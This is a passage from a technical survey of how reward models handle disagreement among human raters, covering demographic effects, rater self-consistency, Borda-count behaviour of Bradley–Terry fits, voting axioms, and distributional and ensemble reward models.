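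Rastogi and colleagues also divided the agreement within each group by its members' agreement with everyone else. The ratio was 1.04 for women and 1.12 for Black raters, so members of these groups agreed with one another only slightly more than with outsiders. It rose to about 1.4 for Black raters aged 18 to 27 and 1.3 for those aged 28 to 43. No other combination of two traits stood out clearly after the researchers corrected for the number of combinations they tested. East Asian and Latinx raters aged 44 and over had ratios of 0.83, so members of each group agreed more with outsiders than with one another.

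Other studies have found that background explains very little. For *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in scores, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3%.

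Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues tested how well different kinds of information about a rater help a language model predict that person's other ratings. On political opinions, demographics helped a lot, mainly because they included party affiliation. On DICES and a hate-speech dataset, demographics added little, while examples of the rater's own past ratings helped much more. Yet DICES raters can judge safety in similar ways without sharing an age, gender or ethnicity. When the researchers sorted them into just two clusters by the values their ratings implied, the clusters kept 60% of the useful information in the examples of past ratings.

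Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, offer one reason why some earlier studies found larger effects. They reanalysed four datasets of harmful language, including POPQUORN, in which 262 people made 13,036 ratings, or about 50 each. A few harsh raters can shift a group's average, so an analysis that treats those ratings as independent will greatly overstate the certainty of differences between groups. An earlier analysis of POPQUORN had found demographic effects, but when Maurer and colleagues gave every rater a separate baseline, no demographic trait had a clear effect by itself, either in POPQUORN or in a larger hate-speech dataset.

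Some combinations of factors still mattered. Older raters in POPQUORN reacted more strongly to hateful words than younger ones did. In the hate-speech dataset, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, but among liberals, older raters gave higher ratings. An analysis of age alone would miss this because the two effects are in opposite directions.

Giving raters separate baselines doesn't always remove group differences. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) also allowed for differences between individuals, but still found that Black participants rated chat responses as 58% more sensitive than white participants did. The percentage probably refers to the odds of a higher rating, which is what this type of regression estimates. Maurer and colleagues used a cautious method that pushes small, uncertain effects towards zero, so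 a trait that disappears from their results may still have a small effect.

### How both sides can be right

Much of the apparent conflict comes from how researchers report results. DIVE's probability of 0.57 for Black and white raters would put the two groups' averages a quarter of a standard deviation apart, if the groups were equally large and their scores followed bell curves of the same width. Group membership would then explain about 1.5% of the variance. That is the same order of magnitude as the 2.3% in PluriHarms, which Li and colleagues likewise describe as small but systematic. With nearly 32,000 responses, DIVE can easily detect a difference this small, but the difference is almost useless for guessing what one person will think.

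A small difference can still change decisions. Rastogi and colleagues simulated ordinary safety checks, in which five raters judge each image and their average score decides whether it is safe. Among 450 potentially biased images, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters were each likely to flag 24 to 28 that panels drawn from everyone else would pass. That is about one image in 18, which would add up to many images for a company checking millions.

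*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, finds that identity matters less for some tasks, such as judging whether two words have similar meanings. It also warns against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of applying a fact about a group to each of its members. DIVE supports the claim that Black raters tend to find these images more harmful than white raters do, but that doesn't justify a reward model that assumes a particular Black user will. Group averages are useful for deciding whom to recruit and for checking whether a model serves a group badly, but a personalised reward model needs feedback from the individual user.

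### How often people agree with themselves

One person's feedback is useful only if they would give much the same answer again. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) asked 16 people to label 50 items in each of four language tasks, such as spotting offensive posts, and to label them again two weeks later. People agreed with their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time and with other people's 66.7%.

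Two different people disagreed on about 33% of items. When the same person rated the items again two weeks later, they disagreed with their own earlier answers on about 26%, which is more than three-quarters of the rate between two people. The study was small, Abercrombie and colleagues picked items that earlier raters had disagreed about, and none of the tasks involved choosing between chat responses.

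The 75 repeated judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did involve such choices. Ten people returned after three days and preferred the same response as before in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% when they had first called a response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the true overall rate could plausibly be from about 57% to 79%, and some people who changed their answer may only have moved to "about the same". Even so, the paper used only the stronger preferences to train and test its reward model.

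These results are compatible with *Diverging Preferences*, which left out many of the weakest preferences. A disagreement about length can reflect taste even if the taste is weak. For example, someone might prefer the short answer on Monday, when they are in a hurry, and the long one on Thursday.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent scores in PRISM and found 683 cases in which a person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these cases, the scores were at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. One person gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Some of these differences may be reasonable, because PRISM's raters saw several responses side by side, and a bland greeting looks better beside a worse one.

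In PluriHarms, ratings of differently worded prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the rest. A ceiling effect may explain part of this difference, since a rater who scores nearly everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Demographic and psychological traits did not predict who would be inconsistent, so developers can't solve the problem by recruiting different kinds of people.

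More raters won't necessarily help either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether working conditions shift raters' judgements and whether the effects carry through to the trained model. If a long session makes every rater impatient with long answers, averaging over more tired raters won't remove the bias.

Repeated judgements are less helpful for separating ambiguity from taste. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that raters who disagree with each other but repeat their own answers have real differences of opinion, whereas disagreement between raters who also change their own answers suggests an ambiguous or difficult item. They tested this by having two experts label items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The experts often disagreed with each other, and their final labels didn't match the proposed pattern. For now, the best way to find out whether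 a prompt is ambiguous is probably to ask raters for their reasons.

### Six people in a group

Even when group differences are real, a project may have too few raters to measure them. Suppose it recruits 1,500 people, as PRISM did, and divides them by five age bands, two genders, six regions and four religions. That makes 240 combinations, or cells, with about six people in each. If half of a cell's population prefers answer A, the standard error of the share in the sample is

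√(0.5 × 0.5 / 6.25) = 0.20

or 20 percentage points. The sample could easily show any share from 10% to 90%. Reducing the error to five points would take 100 people in every cell, or 24,000 in total. Having the same six people judge more prompts won't make them more representative of their cell. Real samples are also uneven, so some cells would be empty.

DIVE avoids empty cells by recruiting about 21 raters for each of its 30 groups. But each group supplies only about one rating per image, so the researchers can compare groups across hundreds of images but can't say what young Black women, for example, think of one particular image.

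The usual remedy is partial pooling, which combines a cell's own result with information from the rest of the sample:

estimate = w × share in the cell + (1 − w) × share in the whole sample

The weight w on a cell's own share is τ² / (τ² + s²), where s is the cell's standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the true shares across cells. Suppose τ is 10 points and s is 20 points, so w is 0.2. If 80% of the cell's raters prefer A, compared with 50% of the whole sample, the estimate is 56%. With 100 raters in the cell, s falls to 5 points, w rises to 0.8 and the estimate rises to 74%.

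Pooling reduces the typical error in this example from 20 points to about 9. But assuming that every cell matches the whole sample would give an error of 10 points, so six raters add very little.

A better approach is to pull each cell's estimate towards a prediction based on broader groups. In HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues modelled a person's preference as a baseline plus separate effects for age, ethnicity and politics. A project can estimate these broad effects fairly well. If it divides 1,500 raters into five equal age bands, each band has 300 people and a standard error of about three points.

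Adding a separate effect for each trait fails when traits interact, as age and ideology did in the hate-speech data. A model can also include combinations of traits and shrink the estimated effects of those with little data, which is roughly what Maurer and colleagues did. Even then, pooling works worst for a small group that really is unusual. If 80% of its members prefer A, an estimate based on six of them may still be close to everyone else's average. The surest way to correct it is to recruit more members of that group.

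## What does an ordinary reward model do when raters disagree?

Some disagreement remains after a project removes careless ratings and rewords ambiguous prompts. An ordinary reward model still has to give each response a single score, and its input doesn't include who made which comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to such data implicitly ranks the responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen rival.

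### Why the scores follow Borda count

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs of responses picked uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score. It holds whatever hidden context makes raters disagree, such as their background, their mood or the instructions they received.

The proof rests on what happens at the best fit. Suppose the model predicts that response A beats its rivals 60% of the time on average, but raters actually prefer A 70% of the time. Raising A's score would then improve the fit. If the prediction were too high, lowering the score would help. At the best fit, the two averages must be equal:

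average over rivals z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(z)))) = average over rivals z of the share of raters who prefer A to z

The right-hand side is A's Borda count. If every response also counts as tying with itself, the left-hand side is the same increasing function of the score for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace this equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who worked on it before Bradley and Terry did. They also drop the assumption that pairs are drawn uniformly at random, so each response counts as a rival in proportion to how often it appears.

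Borda count uses only the order in which each rater ranks the responses, not how much they like each one. Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated raters judging options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. From 0.8 upwards, half the raters valued an option at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero, so the average value kept rising. But the fitted scores closely followed Borda count, which drops sharply at 0.8. An option at 0.9, which splits the raters, has the same Borda count as an option at 0.4.

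### Strong preferences count the same as weak ones

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose students value two possible answers as follows:

| | Essay tips | Grant information |
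|---|---|---|
| 80% of students | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 20% of students | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Average value | 0.50 | 0.60 |

If every student picks the answer they value more, essay tips win 80% of comparisons. The reward model then scores essay tips higher by ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39, even though grant information has the higher average value. Most students gain a little from this ranking, but the rest may never learn how they could afford college.

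Reinforcement learning can make the imbalance much larger. Under the usual objective, the best policy multiplies the starting odds between two answers by exp(reward gap / β). If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 1, the policy gives essay tips four times as often as grant information, which matches the split among students. If β is 0.1, the odds become about a million to one in favour of essay tips.

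Borda count isn't really to blame here. With only two options, it agrees with a simple majority vote, so switching to another standard voting rule wouldn't help the low-income students. The problem is that comparisons don't record how much people care. Suppose half of raters value B at 3 points more than A, and the other half value it at 1 point less. B is better on average. Now suppose the first half value B at only 1 point more and the others at 3 points less, so that A is better on average. Both populations split 50–50, and no method can tell them apart from comparisons alone. (Researchers call the worst-case loss of average value "distortion", and some methods, such as Nash learning from human feedback, avoid a single score partly to reduce it.)

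Inconsistent raters do reveal something about how strongly they feel, because people choose less consistently when their preferences are weak. If each student chose randomly, with Bradley–Terry probabilities based on the values in the table, the well-off students would pick essay tips only 52% of the time. The others would pick grant information 71% of the time, and grant information would narrowly win overall. But if all the values were ten times larger, students would choose more consistently, and essay tips would win 58% of comparisons. Real choices between chat responses may be noisy enough for preference strength to affect the result, since people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* often changed their answer when they repeated a comparison.

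Ratings on a scale, such as PRISM's sliders, are a more direct source for the average value of each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to ratings by least squares, the standard method for fitting averages, recovers this value. This requires raters to use the scale in the same way, which they often don't.

Borda count and average value also give the same ranking when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary noise but not for the grant example, where one answer matters a great deal to a minority.

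### How a second choice can win

With three or more responses, Borda count can also overrule a majority. If 55% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A, Borda count puts B first, even though most raters prefer A.

| Response | Share preferring it to each rival | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55% over B, 55% over C | 55% |
| B | 45% over A, 100% over C | 72.5% |
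| C | 45% over A, 0% over B | 22.5% |

A wins a majority against each alternative, but B has the highest Borda count because every rater prefers it to C. The best-fitting scores put B about 0.53 above A, so the reward model predicts that 63% of raters prefer B to A, when only 45% do.

Nobody ranks C first, but A would have won if raters had never seen C. If A and B are equally common, B overtakes A once C makes up more than a tenth of the sampled responses. The chat model that generates the responses determines that share, so the winner can change even if every rater's preferences stay the same.

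Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem with near-duplicate responses, which are common because a language model often words the same answer in several ways. One remedy is to give less weight to responses that resemble many others, but this requires choosing a measure of resemblance.

Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace split votes with the majority's choice before training. This changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many other responses they beat in majority votes. In the example, A beats two, B beats one and C beats none, so A wins.

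### Why raters might misreport their preferences

Under Borda count, people can sometimes get a better result by lying. Suppose the 55% who like A best falsely rank its main competitor, B, last, reporting A, C, B. B's Borda count falls to 45% and C's rises to 50%, so A wins with 55%.

The trick works only if at least 35% of all raters, or nearly two-thirds of A's supporters, take part, so it needs coordination. It can also backfire. If the remaining 45% respond by reporting C, B, A, then C wins with 72.5%, even though every rater actually prefers B to C.

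*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that people who understand the rule could influence the outcome by choosing which comparisons to supply as well as how to label them. Paid raters have little reason to do either, and few would know what the rival responses are. A public website that accepts anonymous votes is more exposed to an organised campaign. A project that relies on a few raters, as HH-RLHF did, is also more exposed, because a handful of them acting together could have a large effect.

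### Two axioms and how reward models break them

In social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, researchers judge voting rules by axioms, which are basic requirements a rule should always meet. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, adapted two of them to reward models. Pareto optimality requires response A to score higher than response B if every rater prefers A to B. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward model to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of responses, if such a ranking exists and the model can produce it.

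Sometimes no such ranking exists, because a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. The second axiom then requires nothing. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that such cycles become almost certain as the number of raters grows, if their preferences can take any form. Real preferences are more structured, so cycles may be much rarer in practice.

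A reward model with unrestricted scores satisfies Pareto optimality. If everyone prefers A to B, then anyone who prefers B to some third response also prefers A to that response, so A has the higher Borda count. The model can still violate majority consistency, as in the three-response example, where the majority ranking is A, B, C and the fitted ranking is B, A, C.

Real reward models can't give every response an independent score, because they have to judge responses they have never seen. A simple reward model computes a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that a language model produces for each response, and training adjusts only the weights. Ge and colleagues proved that fitting such a linear reward with the Bradley–Terry formula, or many similar ones, can violate even Pareto optimality.

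*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) makes the reason clearer with a simple case involving one rater. Responses A, B and C each have two features, with values (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1). The rater gives the features weights of 0.5 and 1, and so values A at 0.5, C at 0.05 and B at 0. The size of the reward model's weights is limited by requiring their squares to add up to 1. Two of the three comparisons involve A, which differs from the other responses mainly in the first feature. The best fit therefore puts nearly all the weight on that feature, with weights of about 1.00 and 0.06. C then scores −0.09 and falls below B, although the only rater prefers C to B.

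Larger weights could fit all three comparisons if nothing limited their size, but disagreement between raters itself limits it. When some raters prefer A to B and others prefer B to A, the formula penalises a large gap between the two scores in either direction, which keeps the weights small. In the proof by Ge and colleagues, two groups of raters disagree about almost everything but agree that one response is slightly better than a near-copy of it. The disputed comparisons determine the fitted weights, and the model wrongly scores the near-copy higher.

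More flexible reward models can still have this problem in theory. Hollender and Kraiczy show that Pareto optimality can fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. They conjecture that it can also fail for transformers, the type of network behind chat models. Their proofs fix the model's size and then construct responses it can't fit, so they don't show how often a large reward model would fail on ordinary data.

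### Ways to restore the axioms

Ge and colleagues propose a new rule to replace the usual fit. It fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some set of weights could rank next, and it never reverses a unanimous preference. The rule satisfies both axioms, assuming a linear reward could reproduce each rater's own ranking. It also requires the majority preference for every pair of responses, which a project would have to estimate from a sample.

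Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual training method and change the data. They prove that linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality if the differences between compared responses cover every direction in feature space evenly and all have the same length. Developers can easily rescale the differences to the same length, but covering every direction evenly is much harder when responses have hundreds of features, and it may require collecting new comparisons.

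Majority consistency still fails in this setting, but Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it is worth having. If 51% of raters share one set of preferences and 49% share another, the axiom requires the reward model to follow the larger group on everything. If a few raters changed sides, the model would have to switch entirely to the other group's preferences. A compromise between the groups would often be better.

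*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) takes the data as given and adds a separate correction to each response's score. Its method finds the smallest total correction that satisfies both axioms, whatever the raters' preferences are. If majority preferences form a cycle, the method ignores enough of them to break the cycle. The corrections exist only for responses in the dataset, so they cannot help score new ones. A second version therefore also penalises mistakes that the linear reward makes without the corrections.

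Nasipuri and colleagues tested this version on data from groups of five people, each of whom ranked four AI-written statements about a topic under public discussion. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit reversed 2.2% of unanimous preferences and 22.7% of other majority preferences. The new method's linear reward reversed 0.4% and 1.7%. Both rewards used the same features, so the features can't explain most of the Bradley–Terry reversals. But the test counted reversals on the same questions used for fitting, so it's unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to new statements.

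### How much the violations matter

In that test, the ordinary method got about one in 45 unanimous preferences backwards, a real but modest defect. The higher rate for majority preferences is harder to interpret because a majority of five raters may be only three to two, and another five people could easily have voted the other way.

Overruling a majority isn't always a mistake either. In the three-response example, B is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 45% of raters. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses like B over divisive ones, which is a sensible policy for a chatbot that has to give everyone the same answer. The usual criticism is that this rewards blandness, because an answer that nobody minds can beat one that some people love and others dislike.

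Siththaranjan and colleagues give a case where the Borda count's choice is harder to defend. Response A has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the other 40%. B has a value of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest, and C has a value of 2 for everyone. A has by far the highest average value and beats both B and C in a majority vote, but B has the highest Borda count. Even here, someone who cares most about the 40% who get nothing from A could reasonably choose B.

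Some voting axioms may not suit reward models. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out that the axiom requiring a vote to elect any option that most voters rank first has no clear equivalent, because a reward model scores many responses and doesn't pick a single winner. They still think new axioms are worth developing for questions with no objectively right answer. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and offer them as a way to compare methods.

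Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* why RLHF works so well in practice if it breaks so many axioms. They answer that it satisfies the main majority axioms under mild assumptions, notably that only one rater judges each pair. The recorded share preferring A to B is then either 0% or 100%, so Borda count ranks responses by how many rivals they beat, as Copeland's rule does.

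Disagreement between raters can still affect a reward model when each pair has only one rater, as in many datasets. Each label then comes from a single person, who may disagree with most of the population. The model also generalises across similar prompts, so it can average the views of different raters even if no two of them judged the same pair.

Disagreement does less harm when the prompt reveals its cause. HH-RLHF combines judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that this mixture did not confuse a reward model, contrary to their expectation, because most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour and the model could distinguish them from the helpfulness prompts. They then had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion, so that the prompt no longer revealed which criterion had been used.

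Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a chat model's safety training. When tested on them, a reward model trained only on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful response for 4% of prompts, compared with 25% for one trained on a mixture of both label types and 52% for one trained only on helpfulness labels. The proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of scores instead of one. A rater's identity is usually much harder to infer from a prompt than whether the rater was judging helpfulness or harmlessness in the original data.

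## How can a reward model record disagreement instead of averaging it away?

A 70–30 split between answers A and B can come from raters who all lean mildly towards A, or from two camps with firm, opposite views. An ordinary reward model treats both cases the same way. Asking the same people again would distinguish them. A rater who picks A 70% of the time would repeat their earlier choice only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while members of firm camps would always repeat it. Real raters seem to fall in between. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, raters repeated 68% of their choices.

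Few datasets contain such repeats, so researchers have tried to record disagreement using votes alone. Each method relies on its own assumption about what a split vote means.

### Training on the share of votes

A soft label is a training label that records the share of raters preferring a response, instead of the majority's choice. Suppose seven of ten raters prefer A. With a majority label, training minimises −log P(A over B), which keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens, so the predicted chance drifts towards 100%. With a soft label of 0.7, training minimises

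−[0.7 × log P(A over B) + 0.3 × log P(B over A)]

which is smallest when P(A over B) is exactly 70%.

A developer can get the same target by listing each vote as a separate record, because seven records for A and three for B add up to ten times this quantity. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) examines whether the choice between these two methods matters in practice, since training can settle on different solutions even when the votes are identical.

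Most datasets have only one vote per pair. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, filled in the missing votes by having a Llama 3 model judge each training pair ten times. They turned the split into a margin m, which is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.4 for seven to three and 0 for a tie. Training then minimises

−log [1 / (1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)))]

so it demands a wider gap where the simulated raters agree.

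In a test of the method, three people estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. On prompts with several acceptable answers, the correlation between these estimates and the reward model's predictions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On prompts with one correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. This is a modest gain on a small test, and the three people were guessing at other people's preferences. The method also depends on a model's repeated answers varying as people's do, which is doubtful given how alike the simulated raters were in PRISM-X.

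Soft labels have a more basic limitation. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores. The gap is near zero when nobody can tell two answers apart, but also when half the raters firmly prefer a religious reply and the other half a secular one, so a developer can't use the scores to find contested answers.

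### A range of scores for each response

In distributional preference learning, Siththaranjan and colleagues give each response a distribution of scores, meant to describe how the response's value varies with hidden context. More data doesn't shrink the distribution to a single score, because its spread represents disagreement rather than a shortage of data.

One version gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which define a bell curve. The predicted chance that A wins is

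P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Training minimises −log P(chosen over rejected), as usual. A large σ moves all of a response's predicted results closer to 50–50, which is how the model can represent a contested answer.

The other version gives each response a probability for every level in a fixed set of evenly spaced scores. P(A over B) is the chance that a level drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B, plus half the chance that the two are equal. Training again minimises −log P(chosen over rejected).

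A reward model that assigns a probability to each score level can represent opposed camps. Suppose everyone would give A a score of 3 out of 5, while 70% would give B a 1 and 30% would give it a 5. The model can record this split exactly and predict that A wins 70% of the time. A bell curve for B would centre on 2.2, a score nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that disagreement in two datasets often forms clusters or opposite poles, which is a reason to prefer distributions that can have several peaks. The reward model it introduces predicts distributions with several peaks more often when raters disagree more.

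Both versions draw the two scores independently, although a real rater judges both responses. Suppose half of raters value A at 10 and B at 9, while the other half value them at 1 and 0. Everyone prefers A, but A would win only 75% of independent draws. The model must learn different distributions to fit the unanimous choices, so the learned spread isn't a literal record of the scores people would give.

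To see whether the method could detect a known conflict, Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to the helpfulness, harmlessness and mixed data from their jailbreak experiment. They summarised each model by r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within a response)

| Training data | Mean and variance | Score levels |
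|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Mixture | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the conflict, since r² was lowest for the mixture. But an r² value is hard to interpret without another to compare it with, because 0.53 came from mixed criteria in one version and from a single criterion in the other. Developers also can't identify the hidden context from r², because careless raters and groups with opposing preferences both lower it.

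The spread can also make a reward model more cautious. When the researchers scored each response by the 1st percentile of its score distribution, the version with score levels rated the harmful response higher for 13% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. Without this rule the rate was 32%, so recording the spread was not enough by itself.

### Why comparisons alone can't determine the spread

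Suppose A has a mean of 2, B has a mean of 1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The model predicts that A wins 76% of the time. If all four numbers were ten times larger, the prediction would be the same. Fang and colleagues call this an identifiability problem, because many combinations of means and variances fit the same comparisons equally well, even with unlimited data.

Multiplying everything by ten leaves r² unchanged, because both variances grow by the same factor. But raters only compare answers to the same prompt, so their votes can't link one prompt's scale to another's. The problem is worse when a dataset has only one pair per prompt, because a single percentage has to determine two means and two standard deviations. When Fang and colleagues trained a mean-and-variance model on comparisons alone, its means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, and it performed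 about as well as a Bradley–Terry model.

Their solution is to add coarse labels that place each response in one of three categories, such as bad, normal and good. The boundaries between the categories are two fixed thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. If q₁ is the share of judgements that place a response above the lower threshold and q₂ is the share above the higher one, then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁

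where z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂.

If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84% of judgements place a response above 0 and 16% place it above 1, its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is about 0.5. A second response with shares of 60% and 40% would have the same mean but a standard deviation of about 2. The two responses are equally good on average, but people disagree far more about the second. Training minimises the usual loss on soft-labelled comparisons plus a weighted loss for predicting the categories.

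Preference datasets often lack such category labels, so Fang and colleagues used models to produce them in their experiments. They had either an existing reward model or a DeepSeek model score each response, then divided the scores into three bands. A small Llama model trained this way on MultiPref chose the better response in 82% of pairs on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. A soft-label Bradley–Terry model did so in 72% of pairs, and a mean-and-variance model without the extra labels did so in 73%.

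Much of this gain may come from the judging model's knowledge of what makes a good answer, which the competing methods didn't receive. RewardBench treats one response in each pair as correct, so it doesn't test whether the variance matches disagreement between people. The labels contain no such disagreement either, because one model gave each response one category. The mathematics would apply more directly if several raters sorted each response into the three categories, which would be a fairly quick task.

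### Several reward functions at once

A developer can also train an ensemble of several complete reward functions. Each function scores both responses in a pair and so ranks one above the other, as a person would. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025) call an ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the share of functions that score a response higher equals the share of raters who prefer it.

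If raters split 70–30 between responses A and B, ten equally weighted reward functions match that split when seven of them score A higher. If another pair splits raters 90–10, nine functions must score the more popular response higher. Only the order of the scores counts. The error is the squared difference between the share of raters and the share of functions that favour a response, averaged over pairs. If eight functions score A higher instead of seven, the error on that pair is 0.1², or 0.01.

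Perfect calibration would be easy with one function per person, but a small ensemble can come fairly close. Imagine drawing k people at random and copying their preferences into k functions. As in an opinion poll, the share who prefer A will differ from the true share p by chance, with an expected squared error of

p(1 − p) / k ≤ 1 / (4k)

The same limit holds for the average over all pairs, and at least one draw must do as well as the expected result. Some ensemble of ten functions therefore has an error of at most 0.025, equivalent to a typical miss of 16 percentage points. Guaranteeing a typical miss of at most five points would take 100 functions. These numbers don't depend on the size of the population or the number of prompts.

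The proof shows that a good ensemble exists, but nobody can observe people's complete preferences and copy them. Halpern and colleagues also prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble, even for a single prompt with known vote shares. In practice, they train one function at a time, fitting the first to soft labels with squared error. They train each later function on the difference between the raters' votes and the current ensemble's, then readjust all the weights.

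Eight reward functions were trained on each of four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The raters in one dataset were reward models. On prompts not used in training, two to four functions were often enough to match the raters' votes better than any single function that always favours one response over the other. The improvement levelled off at around six functions.

That is an easy standard to beat. A function that always picks A has an error of 0.09 on a pair that splits 70–30, while a soft-label Bradley–Terry model could predict 70% and have no error. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ensembles record votes better than soft labels do.

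An ensemble has an advantage when a developer trains chat models. If the developer trains a separate chat model on each function, seven of the ten chat models will favour A, which preserves the split. If the developer instead trains one chat model on a single score with a small β, it may give the higher-scoring answer almost every time.

### What a calibrated ensemble leaves open

Suppose raters split 70–30 on one question and 70–30 again on another. Ten functions can match both results in very different ways:

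| | Majority on question 1 | Majority on question 2 | In the minority both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same majority | Functions 1–7 | Functions 1–7 | 3 functions |
| Shifting majority | Functions 1–7 | Functions 4–10 | None |

Both ensembles are perfectly calibrated. But if the first describes the population, a chatbot that follows the majority disappoints the same 30% of people on both questions. If the second does, the chatbot disappoints 60% of people on one question each and nobody on both. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that we can't tell which ensemble describes the population from votes without rater identities. Datasets that identify raters, such as PRISM and Community Alignment, can help where the same people have judged both questions.

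A function in the ensemble therefore needn't correspond to any real person or group. One function might favour religious replies and short answers, even if everyone who likes religious replies prefers long ones. This has little effect on how well the ensemble reproduces the overall split on each question, but it matters a great deal if users are supposed to choose the function that suits them.

Votes on pairs also don't show how many people like a response best. Suppose raters split 50–50 on every pair among responses A, B and C. Half of them might rank the responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so that nobody puts B first. Or half might rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, so that B is the favourite of 50%. Collecting full rankings would distinguish these cases.

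An ensemble also doesn't resolve the ambiguity of a 70–30 vote, because it represents every split as a disagreement between opposed camps. If every rater picked A at random seven times in ten, a calibrated ensemble of ten reward functions would still have seven that always score A higher and three that always score B higher. The Bradley–Terry formula is the natural description of such raters, who all lean mildly the same way.

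Halpern and colleagues also offer a way to remove extreme functions, defined as those that disagree with randomly chosen raters much more often than the best possible function does. A low cut-off could remove a large minority's view. In a population that splits 70–30 along the same lines on every question, the majority's function disagrees with a random rater 30% of the time and the minority's does so 70% of the time. If the cut-off were twice the best rate, the lowest multiple their theorem covers, it would be 60%, and the minority's function would count as extreme.

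The trained functions rank responses differently. Halpern and colleagues had each function rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. For functions trained on MultiPref, the correlations between rankings ranged from −0.33 to 0.69, where 1 means identical rankings. Low correlations could partly reflect errors in weak reward models. The differences can also be subtle. For the question "Is the bible based upon facts?", the answers ranked highest by five functions were all cautious and neutral, but some stressed spiritual value and others historical evidence.

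### Does keeping disagreement improve the trained model?

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* used real ratings to test several ways of handling disagreement. For the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five chat responses on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The prompts concerned gender, and the responses came from a model without safety training. Each of the 1,761 responses had about three raters, who gave differing ratings in roughly 85% of cases.

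The researchers used the toxicity ratings to fine-tune seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, by direct preference optimisation. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1. These are the average changes compared with the same models before fine-tuning:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
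| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
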